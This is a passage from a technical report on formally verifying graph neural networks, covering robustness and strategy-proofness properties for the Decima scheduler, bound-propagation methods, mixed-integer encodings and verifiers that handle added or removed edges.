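The most ambitious input set contains every graph in a class, such as every set of jobs with fewer than N stages. Wu and colleagues point out that there are finitely many such graphs, so in principle a verifier could unroll and check each one. There are 342 directed acyclic graphs with at most five nodes, treating graphs that differ only in node names as the same. There are more than a trillion with exactly ten nodes, and a typical five-job state in Wu and colleagues' tests has about 46 stages. A later section describes other methods, which can cover a class without listing its members.

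### Robustness of a node and of a graph

The commonest output condition is that the predicted class stays the same. Let c* be the class the model predicts for node t on the original graph, and let f_c be its score for class c at that node. For each other class c, Hojny and colleagues define the worst-case margin

m(c*, c) = min ( f_c* − f_c ), taken over every graph in the input set

The model is robust at t if this margin is positive for every c other than c*. To classify a whole graph, the models discussed here sum the final embeddings of all nodes and apply one more affine layer to get the scores. The definition of robustness is otherwise the same, but every node contributes to the output, so pruning by distance no longer helps.

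The definition refers to the predicted class, which may be wrong. If the model confidently labels a fraudulent account honest, that prediction can be robust, and the proof then guarantees that no allowed change to the graph will correct it. Tools also differ on how they treat a tie between two classes. Liu and colleagues count it as a successful attack, whereas *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* counts it as robust.

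The robustness radius is the largest global budget at which the prediction is still robust. One can compute it instead of fixing a budget in advance. A radius of zero means that a single edge change can alter the predicted class.

### Checking against one class only

Hojny and colleagues define robustness against every other class, but their tool, SCIP-MPNN, checks only one. With classes numbered from 0 to C − 1, it checks class (c* + 1) mod C, the one after c* in the numbering. The 3,549 ENZYMES cases they report as robust are robust in this weaker sense.

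The weaker check misses every attack that leads to some other class. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* introduces RobLight, Lu, Tan and Benedikt's tool, which can run both checks. The table gives RobLight's results for models with sum aggregation. Each task is one node or graph under one budget setting.

| Dataset | Classes | Tasks | Robust against one class | Robust against every class |
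|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 10,832 | 9,132 | 6,824 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 13,248 | 11,930 | 10,216 |
| Texas | 5 | 732 | 578 | 305 |
| ENZYMES | 6 | 3,600 | 559 | 160 |
| MUTAG | 2 | 1,128 | 58 | 58 |

On Cora, about a quarter of the tasks that pass the weaker check fail the full one. On ENZYMES, more than three in five do, even counting every task on which RobLight timed out as robust. The two checks agree on MUTAG because it has only two classes, so there is only one rival class.

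The statement that the weaker check proves depends on how the classes are numbered, which is usually arbitrary. Checking against a single rival class makes sense when someone chooses that class for a reason. For example, the owner of a model that sorts accounts into "fraud", "needs review" and "honest" may care only that no fraudulent account can pass as honest. Running the check successfully against every rival class proves full robustness.

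### A scheduler that does not reward lying

Wu and colleagues verify that a scheduler is strategy-proof, which means that users cannot gain by misreporting what their jobs need. Requiring the scheduler's decision to stay unchanged would often be wrong, because the scheduler should be free to reconsider if a job really does grow.

The single-step version starts from one concrete state of the cluster, in which the scheduler picks a stage from some job k. Another job, a, belongs to the user who may lie. For each stage i of job a that is eligible to run, let dᵢ be the true total duration of its tasks and tᵢ their true number. (Wu and colleagues list total duration among Decima's inputs, where Mao and colleagues list the average.) The user reports d′ᵢ and t′ᵢ, subject to

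dᵢ ≤ d′ᵢ ≤ α_d dᵢ,  tᵢ ≤ t′ᵢ ≤ α_t tᵢ,  d′ᵢ / t′ᵢ ≥ dᵢ / tᵢ

The constants α_d and α_t, both greater than 1, limit the exaggeration. The last condition prevents the reported average duration from falling below the true one. All other features and all edges stay as they are. If p′ denotes the scores after the lie, the output condition is that no eligible stage i of job a satisfies

p′ᵢ > p′ⱼ for every eligible stage j of the other jobs

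The scheduler must not pick job a next. Wu and colleagues set both constants to 20 in their single-step tests, so a user whose stage has 10 tasks totalling 100 seconds could claim up to 200 tasks and 2,000 seconds. The input set includes a claim of 20 tasks and 400 seconds but excludes one of 40 tasks and 200 seconds, because that would lower the average task duration from 10 seconds to 5.

Suppose the honest scores are 0.9 for job k, 0.6 for job a (the liar's job) and 0.5 for a third job, and the lie changes them to 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The decision moves from job k to the third job, which violates robustness but not strategy-proofness, because the liar gains nothing. If the lie had raised job a's score to 0.85, it would have violated both. On the same input set, robustness implies strategy-proofness, because a decision that never changes never moves to the liar's job, but the converse is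 false.

The property covers only exaggeration about stages that are ready to run. It does not cover understating a job's length, misreporting later stages or splitting one job into several. Understatement is an obvious lie to try on a scheduler trained to reduce average completion time, because running short jobs first usually reduces it.

Wu and colleagues checked 298 cases, choosing states in which the liar's job was a close second. They report 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 undecided cases, which total 305, seven more than the number checked. The counterexamples show that Decima is not always strategy-proof. Because of how they chose the states, the proportions do not measure how often lying would help in ordinary use.

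### Why several stages make the forbidden outputs a disjunction

To prove strategy-proofness, a verifier has to rule out the outputs in which the liar gains. Suppose job a has two eligible stages with scores p₁ and p₂, and the other jobs have two with scores q₁ and q₂. The forbidden outputs are those where

(p₁ > q₁ and p₁ > q₂) or (p₂ > q₁ and p₂ > q₂)

Each bracket is a conjunction of linear inequalities, which a linear solver can handle directly, but the brackets are joined by "or", and no single conjunction can replace that disjunction. When q₁ = q₂ = 1, the scores p₁ = 2, p₂ = −2 are forbidden, and so are p₁ = −2, p₂ = 2, but their midpoint, p₁ = p₂ = 0, is allowed. A conjunction of linear inequalities always describes a convex set, so one that included both forbidden points would also include the midpoint.

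The straightforward solution is to run one query for each eligible stage of job a, and every query must succeed. Wu and colleagues speed this up by treating several stages as one. The next section explains how.

Robustness has the same structure, because the forbidden outputs are those where the second class scores highest, or the third does, and so on. Liu and colleagues express this as a single constraint, that the largest rival score is at least the predicted class's score, and leave the solver to handle the maximum. Checking against one class is appealing partly because it needs only a single linear inequality.

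### Local and global properties

Robustness and strategy-proofness, as defined above, are local properties because each concerns the inputs around one concrete input. A proof of strategy-proofness covers every permitted lie, but only in one state of the cluster. When a task finishes, the state changes and the proof may no longer apply.

A global version would cover every honest state in some set. Wu and colleagues define one for states that share the same graph but did not test it. It requires that whenever honest features X lead the scheduler to pick stage c, no permitted lie X′ leads it to pick job a. In the local version, X is known, so running the model once gives the honest decision before verification starts. In the global version, X is unknown too, which doubles the size of the problem. The verifier needs one copy of the unrolled network to compute the honest scores from X and another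 to compute the scores after the lie from X′, with constraints linking the two inputs.

It also makes one of the constraints harder. The condition on average duration is equivalent to d′ᵢ tᵢ ≥ dᵢ t′ᵢ, which is linear when dᵢ and tᵢ are known. When they are variables, both sides are products of variables, so the condition is no longer linear. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing it with a looser linear one. A proof would still be valid, but a counterexample might rely on a lie that the original condition forbids.

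The global property also specifies which job is lying and which stage the scheduler would pick if no job lied, so covering every case takes a separate proof for each combination. With five jobs that each have two eligible stages, there are ten possible picks and four possible liars for each pick, so a single graph needs 40 proofs.

A property requires a second copy of the model only when it compares two runs and neither input is known in advance. The claim that e_c is at most 1.5 for all features between 0 and 1 covers a wide set of inputs, but it needs only one copy because it concerns one run at a time.

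Some local properties have no useful global counterpart. For example, if no small change to any input could change its class, the model would have to assign the same class to every combination of feature values, because a series of small changes can connect any two. Strategy-proofness can hold globally. A scheduler that runs jobs in order of arrival is strategy-proof in every state because it ignores the features that users could lie about.

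## Proving a property when the graph is fixed

Once the graph is fixed and the property is written down, the remaining task is to prove that a feed-forward network satisfies the property. Most verifiers start with bound propagation. They compute limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, then check whether the limits on the output exclude every forbidden output. If the limits are too loose for that, a verifier can tighten them or split the problem into cases. Unrolled networks tend to produce loose limits, partly because they are deep and partly because one node's embedding affects the output through many paths.

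### Interval bounds

A graph with three nodes is enough to show what goes wrong. Node a has an edge to b and an edge to c, and the update rule is the one from the earlier examples:

eᵥ = xᵥ + ReLU( Σ eᵤ − 1 )

The feature x_a lies between 1 and 2, x_b between 0.5 and 0.6, and x_c between 0 and 0.1. The property is that e_b is always greater than e_c. (If the embeddings were a scheduler's scores, this would mean that b always goes before c.) Since a has no incoming edges, e_a equals x_a, and the unrolled network is

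e_b = x_b + ReLU(x_a − 1),  e_c = x_c + ReLU(x_a − 1)

Both nodes add the same amount to their own feature, so e_b − e_c equals x_b − x_c. This difference lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the property holds comfortably.

Interval bounds, the smallest and largest values used earlier on the two-input network, put both ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, so e_b lies in [0.5, 1.6] and e_c in [0, 1.1]. Both intervals are exact, but the interval they give for e_b − e_c is too wide. It runs from −0.6, the smallest e_b minus the largest e_c, to 1.6, the largest e_b minus the smallest e_c, so the verifier has to return "unknown". To reach −0.6, x_a would have to be 1 at node b and 2 at node c at the same time, but the intervals don't record that both nodes read the same value.

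This situation arises constantly in message passing because each node sends its embedding to all its neighbours. It is unavoidable in Decima because the scheduler compares the stages' scores, which all depend on the same global summary.

Interval bounds can also fail on small ordinary networks. Tumlin and colleagues tested a commercial tool, the MathWorks AI Verification Library, on 40 queries about ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The library offers only interval bounds for properties of that form, and it proved none of the queries. Their own tool's approximate method, which tracks shared terms, proved 19 and averaged less than a second per query. Its exact method proved 17 and timed out on another 17, with a limit of 15 minutes per query.

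### Linear bounds

The remedy is to store formulas instead of bare numbers. DeepPoly, the method that vegas uses, gives every neuron a lower and an upper number and also a lower and an upper linear expression in the neurons of the layer before. To bound an output, it substitutes these expressions backwards until only inputs remain, and inserts the numerical ranges at the very end. In the example x_a − 1 is never negative, so both ReLUs pass their input through unchanged:

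e_b − e_c = (x_b + x_a − 1) − (x_c + x_a − 1) = x_b − x_c

The shared term cancels, which leaves the exact range [0.4, 0.6] and proves the property.

Zonotopes give the same result by representing each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. With x_a = 1.5 + 0.5ε₁, x_b = 0.55 + 0.05ε₂ and x_c = 0.05 + 0.05ε₃, the embeddings are e_b = 1.05 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.05ε₂ and e_c = 0.55 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.05ε₃. Subtracting them cancels ε₁. Tumlin and colleagues use star sets, which have the same form but allow any list of linear inequalities to constrain the unknowns.

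All these methods are exact on affine layers but lose precision at an unstable ReLU, one whose input could have either sign. Suppose x_a may be anywhere from 0 to 2, so z = x_a − 1 lies between −1 and 1. The true range of e_b − e_c does not change, since b and c still add the same amount, but ReLU(z) is no longer a linear function of z. DeepPoly bounds ReLU(z) from above by the line (z + 1)/2 and from below by either 0 or z, choosing the line that encloses the smaller area. A zonotope needs parallel lines, here z/2 and z/2 + 1/2.

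The unrolled network has two copies of the ReLU, one at b and one at c, and the verifier bounds each copy separately. It therefore has to consider cases where b's copy is at the bottom of its range and c's is at the top, even though the two copies always have the same value.

| Bounds on e_b − e_c | x_a in [1, 2] | x_a in [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−0.6, 1.6] | [−0.6, 1.6] |
| DeepPoly | [0.4, 0.6] | [−0.6, 1.6] |
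| Zonotope | [0.4, 0.6] | [−0.1, 1.1] |
| True range | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.6] |

DeepPoly does no better than plain intervals in the second column, whichever lower line it uses. Some newer tools search for the best slope between 0 and 1 for the lower line. Here the best slope is 1/2, which gives the same bound as the zonotope, −0.1, but this is still too low to prove the property.

A converter could merge the two ReLUs, since their inputs are identical, and this would make the bounds exact again. It could not merge them if b had one more incoming edge than c, however small that edge's effect, because the inputs would then differ.

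### Why the losses grow with depth

Affine layers alone can make interval bounds very loose. Suppose a node has a two-entry vector (s, t) and each update replaces it with (s + t, s − t). Two updates give (2s, 2t), so entries that start between −1 and 1 end up between −2 and 2. The computed intervals, however, double at every update and reach [−4, 4], twice the true width. This ratio doubles with every two further updates, so after twenty updates the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

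Linear bounds make no error on that example, but their errors at unstable ReLUs compound in a similar way. If the input to a ReLU ranges from −w to w, the upper line is off by as much as w/2. A range that is too wide therefore produces a larger error, which widens the ranges in the next layer. An overly wide range can also make a ReLU look unstable when its true input never changes sign.

The two columns of the table illustrate this. Suppose a is an intermediate node whose true embedding lies between 1 and 2, but earlier losses of precision have stretched its computed range to [0, 2]. The ReLUs at b and c now look unstable. The width of the zonotope's range for e_b − e_c grows from 0.2 to 1.2, so any later computation that uses this difference starts from a range six times too wide. Sum aggregation makes this worse because it adds the errors of all incoming messages.

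Wu and colleagues warn that the imprecision can grow exponentially with depth, so it could become large in an unrolled Decima network, which has 140 layers.

### Tightening bounds from the forbidden outputs

Ordinary bound propagation runs forward from the inputs and uses the property only at the end. Wu and colleagues use the property much earlier, in a proof by contradiction. They assume that some allowed input leads to a forbidden output, so the verifier can discard any neuron value that is incompatible with a forbidden output. If no possible values remain for some neuron, the assumption is false and the property holds.

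This is enough to prove the property that the linear bounds could not prove. Let e_a be an intermediate value with computed range [0, 2]. Let z_b and z_c be the inputs to the two ReLUs, both in [−1, 1], and r_b and r_c their outputs. Outputs where e_b ≤ e_c are forbidden.

1. At the output, e_b ≤ e_c means that r_c exceeds r_b by at least x_b − x_c, and so by at least 0.4. Since r_b is never negative and r_c is never above 1, r_c must be at least 0.4 and r_b at most 0.6.
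2. Going back through the ReLUs, the upper line (z_c + 1)/2 must reach 0.4, so z_c is at least −0.2. A ReLU's output is never below its input, so z_b is at most 0.6.
3. The narrower range for z_c allows a tighter upper line, r_c ≤ (z_c + 0.2)/1.2.
4. At node a, z_b and z_c are both e_a − 1. With the tighter line, r_c can exceed r_b by at most 1/6, which happens when e_a = 1. A forbidden output needs 0.4, so no value of e_a is possible and the property is proved.

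No step considered separate cases for the sign of z. The gain comes from using the forbidden outputs to shrink the ranges and then redrawing the lines to fit the smaller ranges.

For each neuron, vegas solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest values consistent with the forbidden outputs, the current ranges and the linear approximations of all the layers from that neuron to the output. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on each other, so vegas can solve their programs in parallel.

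If every neuron still has a possible value after the backward pass, Vegas runs another forward pass. This pass computes each layer's bounds from both the forward and the backward ranges of the layer before and keeps the intersection, so the bounds never get looser. Vegas alternates the two passes until a round doesn't settle the sign of any more activation inputs, which usually takes at most six rounds. Wu and colleagues prove the method sound for DeepPoly and for intervals, zonotopes and other kinds of bounds.

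The tightened ranges are valid only for the property that produced them. They cover runs that end in a forbidden output, and other runs may fall outside them. A verifier checking a different property on the same network can reuse the first forward pass but must redo the backward pass.

Because of skip connections, the backward pass in vegas processes a layer only after every layer that reads from it. In the example, b and c both read e_a. If vegas processed a before c, it would still be using the loose upper line for r_c. The range of e_a would shrink to [0.8, 1.2] but would not become empty, and the proof would need another round.

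### Falling back on a mixed-integer program

Forward and backward passes can stop making progress before they reach a proof. Vegas then hands the query to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, the exact encoding uses a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

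r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u·d,  r ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

These constraints force r = z and z ≥ 0 when d = 1, and r = 0 and z ≤ 0 when d = 0. Leaky ReLU also needs only one binary variable, since it is a linear combination of its input and a ReLU.

Given enough time, the solver either finds an input that leads to a forbidden output or proves that none exists, so vegas as a whole is complete. In the worst case the solver has to try every combination of the d variables. Good bounds reduce this work, because a ReLU whose input range lies on one side of zero needs no d, and tighter l and u let the solver rule out combinations sooner. The three-node example has only two d variables. Setting both to 1 or both to 0 gives e_b − e_c = x_b − x_c. The mixed combinations are possible only when x_a = 1, and the difference is the same there.

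### One embedding standing in for several

The straightforward way to prove strategy-proofness is to run one query for each eligible stage of the liar's job. Node abstraction can cover several stages in a single query.

Decima applies the same scoring network to every stage, so the stages differ only in their input embeddings. The forward pass has already computed a range for each entry of each embedding. Vegas takes the smallest box that contains all these ranges and introduces one artificial embedding e′, which may lie anywhere in the box. It then applies the scoring network to e′ once. If no e′ in the box can outscore the other jobs, then none of the real stages can either, because their embeddings all lie in the box.

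Wu and colleagues illustrate this with three stages whose embeddings are single numbers in [−2, 2], [−1, 3] and [3, 5]. The artificial embedding then ranges over [−2, 5].

The box also contains values that no real stage can have. Suppose two stages have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the score is the sum of the two entries, and the best rival scores 1.5. Both stages score 1, so neither can win. The smallest box containing both embeddings includes the point (1, 1), which would score 2, so the combined query fails although the property is true. The box also loses the link between the embeddings and the scoring network's other inputs, the job and cluster summaries. The summaries and the real embeddings both change with the features the liar reports, but e′ can take any value in the box regardless of those features.

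When a combined query fails, vegas removes the stage whose absence shrinks the box most, checks that stage separately, and retries the remaining group with the smaller box. In the three-stage illustration, this is the third stage, and removing it leaves [−2, 3]. If the separate check finds a real counterexample, the property is false and the search ends. If every combined query fails, vegas ends up checking every stage separately, and the combined queries were wasted effort.

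### Results on Decima

Wu and colleagues tested these methods on 298 single-step queries, 66 about states with five jobs and 232 about states with ten. They took the states from simulations of Decima's test workload, up to the point where a third of the stages had been scheduled. The liar could inflate the reported features up to 20-fold, and each query had a one-hour limit on a machine with 32 threads and 128 GB of memory.

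They also ran the bounding methods without the solver. For those runs they lowered the inflation limit to 8, because bounds alone usually fail at higher limits. The table gives the number of queries settled.

| Method | 5 jobs, solver, 20× | 10 jobs, solver, 20× | 5 jobs, no solver, 8× | 10 jobs, no solver, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward bounds only | 26 of 66 | 207 of 232 | 0 of 66 | 0 of 232 |
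| One forward-backward round | 46 | 224 | 22 | 83 |
| Repeated rounds | 49 | 226 | 25 | 94 |

Forward bounds alone proved none of the properties at an inflation limit of 8, although they could prove most of them when the limit was below 1.5. Repeated forward-backward analysis proved 119 of the 298 without any search. Results from the same methods on two image classifiers, with five and eight hidden layers, suggest that depth is part of the explanation. Forward bounds alone proved 55 of 200 robustness properties for these classifiers, and repeated analysis proved 102. The comparison is loose because the networks and properties both differ.

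The solver was essential at the higher inflation limit. Forward bounds plus the solver settled 233 queries there, although the bounds alone were useless even at a much lower limit. The backward pass helped most on the five-job queries, where it nearly doubled the number settled. It also cut the average time per settled query from about 21 minutes to 13, even though the extra queries were presumably harder. On ten-job queries, it settled 19 more but raised the average from 221 to 324 seconds. A single round took 206 seconds on average and settled only two fewer queries than repeated rounds.

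The ten-job queries were easier than the five-job ones, although their networks are almost twice as large. One likely reason is that the liar's stage has to outscore every rival, and there are more rivals with ten jobs. Network size also overstates the difficulty, because only the liar's features vary. The other jobs share no edges with the liar's job, so their stage embeddings are constants, and the lie affects their scores only through the global summary.

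Repeated analysis left 23 queries unsettled. With a two-hour limit, it settled four of these, and the single-round version settled one. The outcome counts given earlier include 28 undecided queries instead of 23, and they add up to 305 instead of 298. The counts in the table are at least consistent with each other.

Wu and colleagues tested node abstraction on the 92 queries in which the liar's job had at least four eligible stages. All 66 ten-job queries were settled both with and without abstraction. They report that abstraction cut the total running time on these queries by 51.2%, though the times in their table give 51.5%. On the 26 five-job queries, abstraction settled 19 instead of 18 and took 36% less time on the queries it settled. Most queries ran two to four times as fast with abstraction. In two cases it did not help or slowed verification, because the combined attempts kept failing.

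Even with these improvements, a typical proof takes minutes on a 32-thread machine and covers one scheduling decision in one state of the cluster. This is fast enough to audit a trained scheduler on selected states, but too slow to check each decision before the scheduler acts on it. Proofs about several decisions in a row build on the same engine and are covered later in this report.

### What general verifiers accept now

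Wu and colleagues found no suitable off-the-shelf verifier in 2022, so they compared vegas only with its own forward-only version, which they describe as equivalent to the best complete setting of ERAN, an established verifier.

The architecture of an unrolled network is no longer much of an obstacle to verifying it. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly VNN-COMP competition in 2025 and 2026, computes its bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' description of the library. According to this description, auto_LiRPA supports many functions besides ReLU, as well as residual connections and "general computation graphs", in which values can branch, skip layers and merge again, as they do in an unrolled network.

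The tool works in broadly the same way as vegas. It computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and adjusts their slopes to make them as tight as possible. If that isn't enough, it splits the problem into cases, for instance by the sign of a ReLU's input, and bounds each case again using the extra constraint. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer program.

Ladner and colleagues list a 2026 benchmark from Collins Aerospace that combines residual connections with Leaky ReLU, as Decima does. The α,β-CROWN team entered every benchmark that year, so its tool at least accepts the combination. Other tools have less complete support. Bright, another entrant, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, and nnenum added "some support" for residual connections in 2026.

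The competition's property language used to be an obstacle too. Its first version allowed forbidden outputs joined by "or", which strategy-proofness needs, but could not express general linear constraints, such as the rule that a liar's reported average task duration must not fall below the true one. It also could not refer to two runs of the same network, which the global version of strategy-proofness requires. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0 removes both limits, and all benchmarks in the 2026 regular track have a version in the new language. PyRAT, which came third, supports properties with several inputs and several networks.

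Neither year's competition ranked Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving. In the work on Decima, Wu and colleagues describe their own engine, which uses Gurobi as the solver, and cite Marabou among the tools they did not compare with. Tumlin and colleagues therefore appear to be mistaken in describing that work as an encoding for Marabou.

A verifier that accepts a network may not be able to settle queries about it in reasonable time. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries in the 2026 regular track, but this is a poor guide to how it would perform on Decima, because the track included no graph neural networks and most of its networks are much shallower. The larger of the two CIFAR-100 image classifiers has 21 convolutional and linear layers, whereas Decima has about 70 affine layers if they make up half of its total.

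The competition offers a rough measure of how much case splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds from the same auto_LiRPA library that α,β-CROWN uses, but without splitting. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Hardware accounts for some of the difference, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

The way a converter writes out the unrolled network can also affect the result. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark called Relusplitter, which turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones, producing a network that computes the same function but is harder to verify. Using pairs of ReLUs to remove skip connections can have the same effect, so it is better to keep the connections if the verifier accepts them.

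Instead of unrolling the network explicitly, the NNV3 tool of Tumlin and colleagues applies each message-passing layer directly to a star set of features. It computes the affine part of a layer exactly and approximates unstable ReLUs. The power-grid tests covered three kinds of graph neural network that predict voltages, with ten graph instances for each, and the features varied by between 0.00001 and 0.01. Tumlin and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of feasibility, not a study of how the method scales. The tool does not yet handle attention.

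Writing a specialised verifier is also less daunting than it was in 2022. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs and case splitting on a graphics processor. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, according to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. It settled 3,108 queries in the regular track, 56 fewer than the winner, and does not appear in the organisers' table of tools with incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers.

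None of these results shows how a current verifier would perform on the Decima queries, including the ones vegas left unresolved. Wu and colleagues released their system and benchmarks, so anyone willing to export the unrolled networks to the competition's format should be able to test this.

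## Proving a property when edges may be added or removed

Every proof so far has depended on a list of edges that the converter fixed before unrolling. If the property allows edges to be added or removed, each allowed set of edges unrolls into a different network, and a proof about one does not cover the others.

When the features are fixed, the simplest method is to run the model on every allowed graph. Suppose 50 edges are close enough to a target node to affect it, and an attacker may delete some of them. A global budget of 1 deletion allows only 51 graphs, but a budget of 10 allows more than 13 billion. If the features can vary too, each graph needs its own proof instead of a single run. Verifiers therefore try to cover many graphs in one computation.

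### One network for all the allowed graphs

A converter can unroll one larger network that contains the current edges and every candidate edge. Each candidate edge has a variable z, which is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if not. If the sender's message is h, the receiver gets m = z·h.

The message h usually varies too, because the features may change or because other candidate edges affect the sender. The product z·h is then not linear, and a mixed-integer program accepts only linear constraints. It can still express the product exactly, because z has only two possible values. If h lies between L and U, four inequalities are enough:

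L·z ≤ m ≤ U·z

h − U·(1 − z) ≤ m ≤ h − L·(1 − z)

When z = 1, the second line forces m = h, and when z = 0, the first line forces m = 0. In both cases the other line has no further effect because h lies between L and U.

Messages are vectors, so each entry needs its own copy of these inequalities. All the copies for an edge share one z across all rounds, because the graph's edges stay the same from round to round. The budgets are linear in the same variables, because they only count removed edges (current edges with z = 0) and added edges (new edges with z = 1). Liu and colleagues write the switch as a pair of if-then rules, with a variable that records whether the edge has changed instead of whether it is present.

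The small model from earlier sections shows the encoding at work. Its update rule is

eᵥ = xᵥ + ReLU( Σ eᵤ − 1 )

and all features lie between 0 and 1. Take three nodes and the single edge a→c. Then e_c = x_c + ReLU(x_a − 1), which equals x_c, so the property "e_c is at most 1.5" holds. Now let b→c be a candidate edge. With L = 0 and U = 1, the larger network is

e_c = x_c + ReLU( x_a + m − 1 ),  0 ≤ m ≤ z,  x_b − (1 − z) ≤ m ≤ x_b

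If z = 0, then m = 0 and e_c is still at most 1. If z = 1, then m = x_b, and e_c reaches 2 when all three features are 1. The solver returns the features (1, 1, 1) and the added edge b→c as the counterexample.

The encoding is exact for any valid L and U, but loose values make the problem much harder to solve. A solver normally starts by letting each z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easy linear problem, and splits into cases only if that problem is inconclusive. Suppose node c has no incoming edges, there are candidate edges from a, b and d, and the budget is 1. At most one message can arrive, so e_c is at most 1. With U = 1, each message is at most its own z, and the three z values add up to at most 1, so the linear problem proves the bound without splitting. With the valid but loose value U = 3, setting each z to 1/3 stays within the budget and allows all three messages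 to equal 1. The linear problem then allows e_c to reach 3, and the solver has to split.

### Edges that change the order of updates

Dependency-order message passing adds a complication, because a new edge can change which nodes must wait for which. In a graph with edges a→b and c→d, nodes b and d can update at the same time, so the unrolled network has one step. Adding b→c creates a chain of four nodes, which needs three steps.

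A new edge can also create a cycle. If the graph contains a→b and the attacker adds b→a, the small model's rule becomes

e_a = x_a + ReLU(e_b − 1),  e_b = x_b + ReLU(e_a − 1)

Neither node's embedding can be computed before the other's. When both features are 1, any two equal embeddings of at least 1 satisfy both equations, so the rule no longer determines the output.

One way to avoid this is to put the nodes in a fixed order and accept only candidate edges that go from an earlier node to a later one. The larger network then follows that order, and its depth depends on the longest path through the current and candidate edges together. This rules out cyclic graphs, but also some acyclic ones. To include those acyclic graphs, a verifier could instead add constraints that forbid cycles and repeat the update for as many rounds as the longest possible path requires.

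Fixed-round models avoid both problems because they perform the same number of rounds on every graph. If the graph has a cycle, information travels around it until the last round. The four methods below all assume fixed rounds, so none of them applies directly to a dependency-order scheduler such as Decima.

### Bounds that take the budget into account

SCIP-MPNN, which Hojny and colleagues published in 2024, encodes a model with sum aggregation as a mixed-integer program. Its main contribution is a way to compute tighter bounds L and U from the graph and the budget. Suppose a node has five incoming edges that carry the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker may delete any of them. Without a budget, the smallest possible sum is 0. With a budget of 2, at least three edges remain, so the sum is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. SCIP-MPNN can compute these bounds once at the start or tighten them during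 the search, as the solver fixes individual edges as present or absent.

In tests reported in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, SCIP-MPNN handled both edge additions and deletions for graph classification. Liu and colleagues describe it as limited to deletions, which is true only for node classification.

Liu and colleagues' verifier, GNNEV, extends budget-aware bounds to maximum and mean aggregation. They illustrate the bounds with a node that has three neighbours. One is fixed and has a value in [0, 1]. The attacker may disconnect the other two, which have values in [2, 3] and [3, 5]. The attacker may also connect two further nodes, with values in [−3, 4] and [−2, 2]. The budget is 1. The table gives their bounds for the maximum and the mean, and the corresponding bounds for the sum.

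| Aggregation | Ignoring the budget | With a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | [−3, 5] | [2, 5] |
| Mean | [−1.67, 3.33] | [0.5, 3.25] |
| Sum | [−5, 15] | [2, 13] |

For the maximum, the single change that reduces the lower bound most is disconnecting the neighbour whose value is in [3, 5]. The neighbour in [2, 3] remains, so the maximum cannot fall below 2. The cruder lower bound of −3 is loose even without a budget, because the fixed neighbour alone keeps the maximum at 0 or above.

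For the mean, a value of −1.67 would take four changes (two deletions and two additions). With one change, the lowest mean comes from connecting the node in [−3, 4], which gives (0 + 2 + 3 − 3)/4 = 0.5. In general, for each possible split of the budget between deletions and additions, GNNEV picks the neighbours that make the mean largest or smallest.

(For the sum, the formula that Liu and colleagues print gives a lower bound of 0 instead of 2. When it removes the neighbour in [3, 5], it subtracts 5 from a total to which that neighbour had contributed only 3. The result is still a valid bound.)

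Liu and colleagues prove that their bounds for the maximum and the mean are tight for a single aggregation, meaning that some permitted change reaches them. Across a whole network the bounds can still be loose, because each node's bound is calculated as if the attacker used the entire global budget on that node. If the budget is 1, the bounds for two neighbouring nodes can each include a separate change, although the attacker can make only one in total.

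The bounds get looser with each layer, as they did when the graph was fixed. On the citation graph Cora, with sum aggregation and a budget of 1, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.58 in the first layer, 7.46 in the second and 91.94 in the third. Ignoring the budget widened the third-layer gap only to 104.66. Accounting for the budget mattered far more on a graph of Yelp reviews, where it reduced the average third-layer gap from 7,880 to 712.

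### Encoding the maximum and the mean

Maximum and mean aggregation also complicate the encoding. Computing a mean requires dividing by the number of incoming edges, which now depends on the z variables. GNNEV avoids the division by requiring that the number of edges times the mean equal the sum of the messages. This constraint multiplies two variables, but a solver can still treat it exactly because the number of edges is a whole number with few possible values.

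GNNEV uses the solver's built-in function for the maximum. The constraints in Liu and colleagues' paper include a zero for every absent candidate edge. This is harmless after the first layer, because ReLU outputs are never negative, but it can give the wrong maximum in the first layer if features are negative. Suppose a node has two neighbours with features −2 and −1, and the attacker deletes the edge from the neighbour with −1. The true maximum is then −2, but the paper's constraints give 0. The program may handle this case differently, so it is worth checking before applying the encoding to data with negative features.

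### Starting from the output

In node classification, most of the encoding describes nodes far from the target. In the earlier example where every node has ten neighbours, the last round of a three-round model uses the vectors of 11 nodes, and the first round uses those of 911.

GNNEV therefore encodes the layers from last to first. It computes bounds for every layer, then gives the solver only the last layer, the forbidden outputs and the bounds on that layer's inputs. If no values within those bounds lead to a forbidden output, the prediction is robust, and GNNEV doesn't need to encode the earlier layers. Otherwise it adds the preceding layer and tries again, keeping what the solver derived in the previous attempt. Once all the layers are included, the encoding is exact, so any solution the solver finds is a real attack.

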